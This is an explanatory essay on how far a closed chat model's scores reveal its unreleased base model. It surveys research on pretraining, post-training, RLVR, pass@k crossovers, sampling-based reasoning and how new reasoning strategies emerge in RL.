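# Judging an unseen base model from the chat model built on it

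## Base models, post-trained models and the problem of inference

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers train one in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and, in recent systems, work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use post-trained models. Their developers do not release the base models, so an outsider who wants to know how much pretraining has improved must infer it from the post-trained models. Researchers disagree about how well this can work.

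### From next-token prediction to reasoning mode

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token in a passage, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pretraining loss is the mean of −log p over all tokens in text held out from training, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in the run. Late in pretraining, many developers switch from general web text to selected material such as mathematics and code, a step called mid-training or continued pretraining. This step can have a large effect. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 small models from scratch, varying one stage at a time. A model with 1 billion parameters that skipped the mathematical text solved 6% of a set of grade-school maths problems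 after fine-tuning. The same model solved 21% when it was first trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with 8 billion of ordinary web text.

A base model can respond to a request by writing more requests instead of answering it. A prompt from January 2022 asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The output that The Decoder printed begins "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old" and moves on to relativity and the Big Bang. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises, but it doesn't indicate whether GPT-3 had stored anything about the Moon landing. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3, replied with a sentence about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

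OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT in steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), human labelers wrote example answers and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce outputs that the second network scored highly. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also gives an early example of how judging a base by its chat model can mislead. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a ranking by user preference would have put the far smaller base on top.

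Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human rankings with a check that a program can run. The model makes several attempts at a maths or coding problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable, without anyone having to write out a solution. Models that have gone through much of this training tend to produce long workings before they answer, and developers market that behaviour as a reasoning mode. Given the Moon prompt, a reasoning model might draft an explanation and replace the words a six-year-old would not follow before replying. The tokens it generates before the reply are its inference compute, and the user can often choose how many. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's record of retired models, lists a general model with its reasoning setting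 turned to "pro" as the replacement for the separate models o3-pro and gpt-5-pro. One model name may therefore have several quite different scores, depending on the reasoning setting.

### Three meanings of a better base model

When people call one base model better than another, they may mean that it has a lower pretraining loss. They may also mean that it has a higher raw score, which researchers measure by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, so that the natural continuation is an answer, and counting how often the base model gets it right. Or they may mean that it has higher attainable performance, the score it could reach after good post-training. Outsiders usually care about attainable performance, but it is the hardest of the three to define because what counts as good post-training changed between 2023 and 2026.

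Lower loss usually comes with a higher raw score, but the correlation is loose. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model. Every version with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks than the baseline's 41.0%, but the version with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. Some of this mismatch is noise, since at this size a 0.05 difference in loss corresponds to only one or two points of accuracy.

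A base model with higher loss can perform better after fine-tuning, for reasons other than noise. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. Among their 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the customary decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but the base trained with a decay of 0.3 did better after fine-tuning. The stronger decay made that base somewhat less accurate at prediction but easier to retrain.

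Raw scores can mislead in the same way. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving on every benchmark between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the 3-trillion snapshot did up to 3% worse than the earlier one at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science test, which put it level with a snapshot trained on half as much text. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may not occur in frontier models.

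How well a base model's test scores predict its performance after post-training depends largely on how closely the test resembles the job that post-training prepares the model for. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and their post-trained versions' scores on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical advice. They then built a closer test from pairs of answers, one that met every criterion of a marking scheme and one that broke a few, and counted how often a base model gave the better answer the higher probability. On a test of complex instructions, that count correlated at 0.91 with performance after post-training. The count was also higher for Qwen3-4B-Base than for the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and the smaller model did perform better after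 reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in maths, where snapshots with a higher pass@k (the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right) generally stayed ahead after reinforcement learning.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained models and grouped them by the pretraining compute of their base models. They then estimated the attainable score for each compute budget, defined as the score that only the top 2% exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 54% on the hardest tier of MATH, a set of competition problems. The attainable score hardly ever fell as compute rose, although raw base models' scores often did. Raw base models scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but far below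 it in maths and instruction following. Because the estimate is for a compute budget rather than a particular base model, a base trained on unusually good data could exceed it.

### One score, several causes

All of those comparisons required the base model, or at least its compute. An outsider facing a closed product has a score, and the score depends on several things together:

- the base model, including whatever selected data its developer added late in pretraining;
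- post-training, both its methods and its quantity;
- inference compute, meaning the length of the workings and the number of attempts;
- the test set-up: the wording of the prompt, the tools on offer, the rules for reading off an answer.

Training on material that resembles the benchmark's tasks can enter through mid-training or through post-training, so it blurs the line between the first two.

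Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a benchmark and its new one scores 72. Here are three ways that 12-point gain could have come about.

| Cause | Better pretraining | Same base, better post-training | Cheaper base, longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +9 | 0 | −2 |
| Post-training | +1 | +8 | +6 |
| Inference compute | +1 | +3 | +7 |
| Test set-up | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +12 | +12 | +12 |

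Published scores alone can't show how much of the difference between two chat models comes from their base models, their post-training or the way they were tested. An outsider can reduce the differences in testing by running both models with the same prompt, scoring rules and token limit. Suppose an 8-point gap remains. Post-training could account for all of it, or the base model could. A better base could also have added 12 points while post-training took away 4. OpenAI reported such a loss in 2022, when tuning GPT-3 only on customers' tasks made it worse at some academic ones, and called it an "alignment tax". The remaining gap is a single number, so it can't determine the effects of both the base and post-training. More benchmarks of the same kind don't solve this, because each adds unknown effects of its own.

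The real gains can be this large. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. The average evaluation score of the institute's OLMoE chat model rose from 35 to 48 between two releases, with most of the pretraining unchanged. The evaluation set-up usually has a smaller effect, but it still affects scores. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter base model scored 6% on a coding benchmark under strict answer-format rules and 8.8% under relaxed ones.

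The table also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the effects of the causes don't simply add up as it implies. Qi and colleagues' results on maths problems show this. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 12.8% after SFT, with a single answer per problem. Three changes each raised this score when made alone. Switching to a 4-billion-parameter base trained on the same number of tokens added 9.2 points, reinforcement learning added 4.7, and taking the majority vote of sixteen sampled answers added 1.4. These gains sum to 15.3 points, but making all three changes together raised the score by 22.0, to 34.8%. The extra 6.7 points can't be assigned to any single change. Majority voting, for example, added 1.4 points to the small fine-tuned model but 7.0 to the large one after reinforcement learning. So even a developer with every checkpoint could not say what share of a gain came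 from pretraining without first choosing an order in which to count the changes.

A developer, unlike an outsider, can give different base models identical post-training. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned a new base model, 801-30B-A3B, and several rivals on the same 6.33 billion tokens of SFT data, with no reinforcement learning. On 13 general benchmarks, the new model averaged 81.34 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 83.76. The Qwen base had also ranked higher before tuning. On five tests of factual knowledge, long documents and learning from context, the new model led 28.70 to 20.54. Which base is better therefore depends on the test, even when post-training is the same, and more extensive post-training might change the order.

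### Who still releases base models

Outsiders could once test OpenAI's base models directly. The first models OpenAI sold through its programming interface (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, all GPT-3 models) were base models. InstructGPT became the default in January 2022, but the base models remained available. OpenAI shut the four originals down on January 4, 2024. It gives two shutdown dates for another base model, code-davinci-002, with March 23, 2023 in its list of coding models and January 4, 2024 in its list of base models. The replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were also base models, "not trained with instruction following" in the words of OpenAI's *davinci-002* page. Microsoft gives January 27, 2025 as their retirement date on its own cloud. OpenAI scheduled their shutdown for September 28, 2026, and by November its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them, which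 is consistent with their removal. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will not let even existing customers start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, so outsiders will also lose one way of seeing how its models respond to further training.

In late 2026, base models come mainly from developers who publish their weights. *No Second Run* (November) could compare its model with base checkpoints of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi-Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Li and colleagues used bases from DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM-4.5) and ByteDance (Seed-OSS). The European Open Source AI Index, in an overview updated in August, adds the Swiss Apertus, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Where bases are public, developers can compare them directly. The makers of Trinity Large did so and found their base practically identical in performance to the GLM-4.5 base,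 according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

The flagship GPT, Claude and Gemini models are available only in post-trained form, though Google does release base models for its open Gemma family. Meta, whose Llama releases had included base models, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without weights or a paper on its architecture, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The same newsletter puts the best open models about four months behind the closed frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. The index rates finished models, so the gap between their base models could be much wider or narrower.

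### What depends on the answer

Forecasters have the most obvious reason to ask where a gain came from, because to predict what the next, larger pretraining run will add, they need to know what the last one added. If the 12 points in the toy case came from the base model, a larger run may well add more, but if they came from longer reasoning, the developer has to spend extra compute on every answer to get them.

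Claims that pretraining has stalled are also hard to judge from chat models. Around the release of Claude 3.7, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that most of the improvement in versions 3.6 and 3.7 had come from post-training and that a bigger base model was on its way. It would therefore have been wrong to credit those gains mainly to pretraining, or to conclude that larger base models no longer helped, since Anthropic had not yet released one.

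Safety evaluations may understate what later training could bring out of a model. An evaluator who finds that a released model cannot do something dangerous has tested its base with only one round of post-training. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this concern. They found that the level of maths performance attainable with a fixed amount of pretraining compute kept rising from one period to the next, although the level on knowledge tests barely moved. Part of the rise in maths may come from newer bases trained on better data with the same compute, so it does not prove that further post-training could have improved the older bases by that much.

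How much an outsider can infer about the base model depends on what post-training does, on which there are three main views. The first is that post-training mostly brings out what the base model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest version of this view, that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance. If so, a finished model's scores give at least a lower bound on what its base could do. The second view is that modern post-training changes the model too much for its scores to reveal the base. Its defenders can cite *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, in which a 14-billion-parameter model with no pretraining reached 51% on a coding benchmark after heavy fine-tuning, against 60% for its pretrained counterpart. The third view is that most scores are a poor guide to the base, but a few properties, chiefly the stock of rare facts a model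 can recall, change so little in post-training that outsiders can still measure them.

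## The view that post-training brings out what the base model already has

### Superficial alignment and elicitation

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Meta and three universities, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training only teaches the model which of the many formats it has picked up to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach it. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, taken mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning.

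Human judges compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five other chat models on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. When the team added 30 sample conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model to converse, so the base model probably had most of that ability already.

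These tests mainly measured chat style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that good chat answers require mostly cosmetic changes, and that LIMA's results don't show how much post-training improves reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment and measure it on maths, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. That part accounted for much of the effect of post-training, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it.

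Nathan Lambert holds a related view but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects, he describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model", which he calls elicitation. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race of the year. The best teams then gain more speed from a season of adjustments than from a new chassis. Zhou and colleagues expected a small, well-chosen dataset to be enough, whereas Lambert thinks post-training can improve performance a great deal and more data helps it do so. In his view, a few thousand examples can raise scores on chat tests, but the gains often don't carry over to harder tasks.

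Lambert's main evidence comes from maths. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives better results than developers once got by fine-tuning models on millions of worked solutions. He infers that the reinforcement learning must be strengthening behaviour already latent in the base model. He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, so it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

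Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of the gains he credits to elicitation could come from a better base model. An outsider who applied his account without noticing this would underestimate the base model's contribution.

Much of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. An ability could be present and still take a lot of work to bring out. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), critics have assumed that if a model had an ability, a little fine-tuning would quickly bring its performance to a maximum, so continued gains from more data would refute the hypothesis. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how much information it takes to specify something. Without a definition of this kind, the claim in *Continually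 self-improving AI* that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance is hard to test, because it is unclear how often a base model must succeed at a task before the task counts as within the ceiling.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) directly compares a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ranking-based method that also produced InstructGPT. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came primarily from pretraining.

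The set-up favoured that result. OpenAI put similar solved questions in each prompt, so the base model didn't need post-training to answer in the right form. RLHF also rewarded answers that people liked, rather than correct solutions to hard problems. The finished GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the website Leetcode. RLVR trains models on problems of this kind, and the exam comparison can't show how much that training would have added.

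### How pass@k separates rare success from failure

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may be unable to solve it, or may solve it only occasionally. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a problem the model solves in 2% of attempts, pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%.

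In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. They sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% straight into the simpler formula gives only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, because an unluckily low success rate reduces the result by more than a luckily high one increases it. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates for all its problems.

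One model can lead at k = 1 and another at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 16%. With 128 attempts, the trained model scores 50% and the base model about 96%.

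### Where base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. For maths, they compared the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. Most of the RLVR versions were trained on two public sets of maths problems. The team sampled every model at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the hardest. The prompts contained no worked examples.

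The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two trained models chosen for their strength on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem maths competition, initially led their bases by up to nearly 30 points, but they also lost their leads as k grew. The 7-billion-parameter base solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

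The team found the same pattern in coding and in maths problems with images. In those tests, though, the starting models had already had some post-training, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model was unstable and worked less well. The results therefore show what the reinforcement learning stage did, but are weaker evidence about base models.

Yue and colleagues also examined whether the trained models' reasoning was new. They sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from the trained 7-billion-parameter model and calculated how likely the base model was to produce each answer. The probabilities were typical of the base model's own more likely answers. This suggests that training had made existing lines of reasoning more frequent, though two problems provide only weak support for a general claim.

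How RLVR works helps explain why it might do this. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, a problem that the base solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in only 15% of groups. Training therefore mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds fairly often, which can make rarer ones even less likely.

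In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which is easier. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
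| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the first-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. The base does not always win at large k. After 150 steps, the trained model was still ahead on MATH500 at 256 attempts. All six reinforcement learning algorithms the team tried beat the base there, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six narrowly beat it.

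This run also weakens Lambert's argument from the small number of training problems. There were only 2,000 problems, but each step used 128 of them, with eight attempts at each. By step 450 the model had made about 460,000 attempts, each either rewarded or not, so it could have learned more than one would expect from 2,000 problems.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The distilled model scored well above its base model at every value of k they tested. They concluded that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning, whereas the RLVR they studied could not.

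### Getting reasoning from a base model without training it

If RLVR only makes a base model's likelier answers more frequent, a different sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability the base model gives each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to one, which makes probable answers far more probable.

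Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose there are three possible two-token answers. One starts with A and has probability 0.4, and two start with B and have probability 0.3 each. If a low temperature raises each token's probability to the fourth power, the first token has weight 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so it is B 84% of the time. If we instead raise the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for B, so the first token is A 61% of the time. Karan and Du argue that the whole-answer method suits reasoning, where an early step can look promising and still lead only to weak continuations.

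Calculating these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program has the base model write a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version, depending largely on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model, and never checks whether an answer is correct. It tries ten such rewrites before going on to the next block.

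They compared the method with GRPO training on maths problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages correct on one final answer were as follows.

| Method | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

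On MATH500, the new sampling method recovered 25 of the 29 points that reinforcement learning added, and a low temperature alone recovered 19. The base model could evidently do most of what the trained one did, but seldom did so under ordinary sampling. However, Karan and Du estimate that the method generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal answer, so it substitutes inference compute for training.

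The largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning, about 60 points on HumanEval, is less informative because it comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is already a post-trained model. Much of the advantage also reflects a poor training run, in which GRPO lowered the model's coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

A base model's first-attempt score also depends heavily on how researchers sample it. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Karan and Du got 49.8% with the same model and test, and 62.8% when they sampled at a low temperature. The choice of baseline could therefore change an estimate of how much post-training added to this model by almost 30 points.

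### What the view would let an outsider infer

If post-training mainly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, a finished model's score overstates how often its base gets a problem right on one attempt. It may also understate the range of problems that the base can solve at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues' 450-step model scored 42 points higher than its base on MATH500 with one attempt per problem, but 5 points lower on the Omni-MATH test problems with 256 attempts.

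The view also suggests a way to compare closed models. An outsider could sample several hundred answers to each problem in a set from two releases and compare their pass@k curves. If the newer model did better on the first attempt but no better with 256 attempts, a plausible explanation would be better post-training of a similar base. A higher score with 256 attempts would suggest a better base.

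Two of Yue and colleagues' findings limit this method. Longer reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, so if a developer improved the base and also trained for longer, the score might not change. Distillation raised pass@k at every k without changing the base. An outsider usually can't tell whether a company trained a released model on the outputs of a larger, unreleased one. If it did, the range of problems the released model solves may reflect the larger model more than its own base.

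An outsider also can't use this method to work out how good a base could become. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and on the Omni-MATH test problems every trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base's pass@256. Even if the base's pass@256 is a true ceiling, better post-training could still raise a finished model's score a lot.

Inferring a base model's abilities from its chat model may be safer for abilities that post-training doesn't target. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning left scores on six benchmarks outside maths essentially unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. The scores of a model post-trained only by reinforcement learning could therefore be a fair estimate of its base model's scores on such tests. Most developers also use SFT, so their finished models may score lower on these tests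 than the base models would.

### Lucky guesses, small models and short training runs

A model that gets hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's lead at large k could in principle come partly from such guesses.

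Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in two ways. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer the 30 AIME problems without any reasoning, and removed the 12 that it got right only occasionally. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same as before. They also read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME it had one for 5 of 6, excluding a seventh problem that the team could not judge. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains some of the successes, but probably not most of them.

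A solution with a sound method can still reach the right answer partly by luck. Yue and colleagues print an example of what they consider correct reasoning by the base model, on a problem about the possessions of a town's residents. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, giving the correct answer of 73.

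The crossing also appeared on coding problems, which are much harder to solve by guessing because a program has to pass every test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although those comparisons did not start from true base models.

It is much less certain how far the results apply to frontier models. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from a single family, Qwen2.5. Lambert expects larger base models to absorb a wider range of changes in post-training. If he is right, experiments on small models could understate what post-training can do. The GPT-4 comparison comes from a frontier model, but it predates RLVR.

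The training runs were also short by frontier standards. The table of training steps stops at 450, and the problems required one answer each, with no chance to act, see the result and try again. It is unclear whether longer training would widen the base's lead at large k or reverse it. Pass@256 was still falling at the end of that run, which suggests the lead would widen. In a shorter run, however, raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training on a larger scale could eventually take a model past its base. They suggested that better exploration and multi-turn tasks might help. Some other researchers report that reinforcement learning has already added abilities a base model lacked. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* concluded that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens existing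 ones depends on the training pipeline, which outsiders rarely know for closed models.

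## The view that post-training changes the model too much for its scores to reveal the base

Post-training can make a chat model's scores a poor guide to its base model in two ways. It can add abilities the base lacked, so that a high score reflects pretraining less than it seems to. It can also remove traits that an outsider would want to measure, such as the base's skill at predicting ordinary text. The evidence for such losses is fairly clear. Researchers disagree more about whether post-training adds abilities, partly because they don't agree on what counts as a new one.

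### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RLVR versions when both get enough attempts, but the training runs in that study were short. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite two earlier papers that suggest otherwise. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that its base failed even with extensive sampling. If so, a finished model's success on a problem does not show that its base could have solved it. The elicitation side can reply that Yue and colleagues' model did worse at 256 attempts the longer it trained. But training length may not fully explain the difference, since Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*,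 describe the ProRL approach as both longer and carefully controlled.

In the other paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have. Their task is to predict what a string becomes after a transformation. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles each letter. A model may know that f turns "cat" into "tac" and that g turns it into "ccaatt", yet be unable to work out f(g("cat")), which is "ttaacc". They report that reinforcement learning can teach this to a model that already knows the separate transformations, and they count it as a new skill. A blog post about the work, with the same title (2025), adds that they blame many earlier negative results on unsuitable evaluations.

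Abdulsalam and colleagues are themselves sceptical of this evidence. The experiment starts from a large pretrained model, whose training text may already have contained many combined operations, so reinforcement learning could just have made an existing behaviour more frequent.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models still failed in almost all cases when a problem needed two skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next. Models that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning learned to handle three to five parts through reinforcement learning, while those that had seen only single calculations didn't improve at all despite the same practice on longer chains. This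 may be because a model that has never linked two calculations almost never completes a chain of three, so it gets no reward to learn from.

*Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of linked problems, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. This compares two kinds of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved the chains with more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Two developers could therefore give the same base the same amount of training and get quite different abilities.

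Pass@k can miss this kind of learning because it measures only whether answers are right, not how the model reached them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that had not appeared in that training. They learned balanced arrangements such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) before deeply nested ones such as 9 − (2 × (3 + 1)). However, the base model's pretraining data may well have included similar arithmetic.

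### Shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar to rule out prior exposure. The grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more short strings, and each string contracts back to only one letter. For example, "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a. The pretraining text was random chains of single expansions and contractions. In post-training, the model had to contract a long string to the single letter from which the researchers had built it. It earned a reward only if it followed the required format and ended on the right letter.

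Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. The easiest problems fit within that limit when solved one contraction at a time, and each further level of difficulty needed one more step than the limit allowed. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the top two levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

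It did so by finding shortcuts. One contraction at a time, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" directly, and to carry out independent contractions in a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the grammar, and they found that the model relied increasingly on valid shortcuts while invalid ones stayed rare. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single contractions at around 12,500.

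Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers worked faster at first but soon stopped helping. A correct answer can include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and fine-tuning teaches the model to copy that step. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that appear more often in the failures less likely. The fine-tuned model also tried plenty of shortcuts, so the advantage of reinforcement learning here came from selecting among them better.

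Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They wrote the circuit operations in unfamiliar symbols and first fine-tuned the model on single simplification steps. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required.

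These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent. The elicitation side can still reasonably reply that the length limit created much of the gap. A base model allowed longer answers might solve the hard grammar problems one step at a time. It had also never practised working towards a target, since its pretraining chains were random. The circuit experiment used a fine-tuned model for comparison, so it can't show what the original base could have done.

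Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that the final model depends on what its base learned, and one of their experiments shows this. They varied how often contractions followed one another in the pretraining text. Models that had mostly seen isolated contractions never reliably developed shortcuts, even when the text contained more contractions overall. But an outsider who saw a model without shortcuts could not tell whether its base was unsuitable or its training had stopped after 4,000 iterations.

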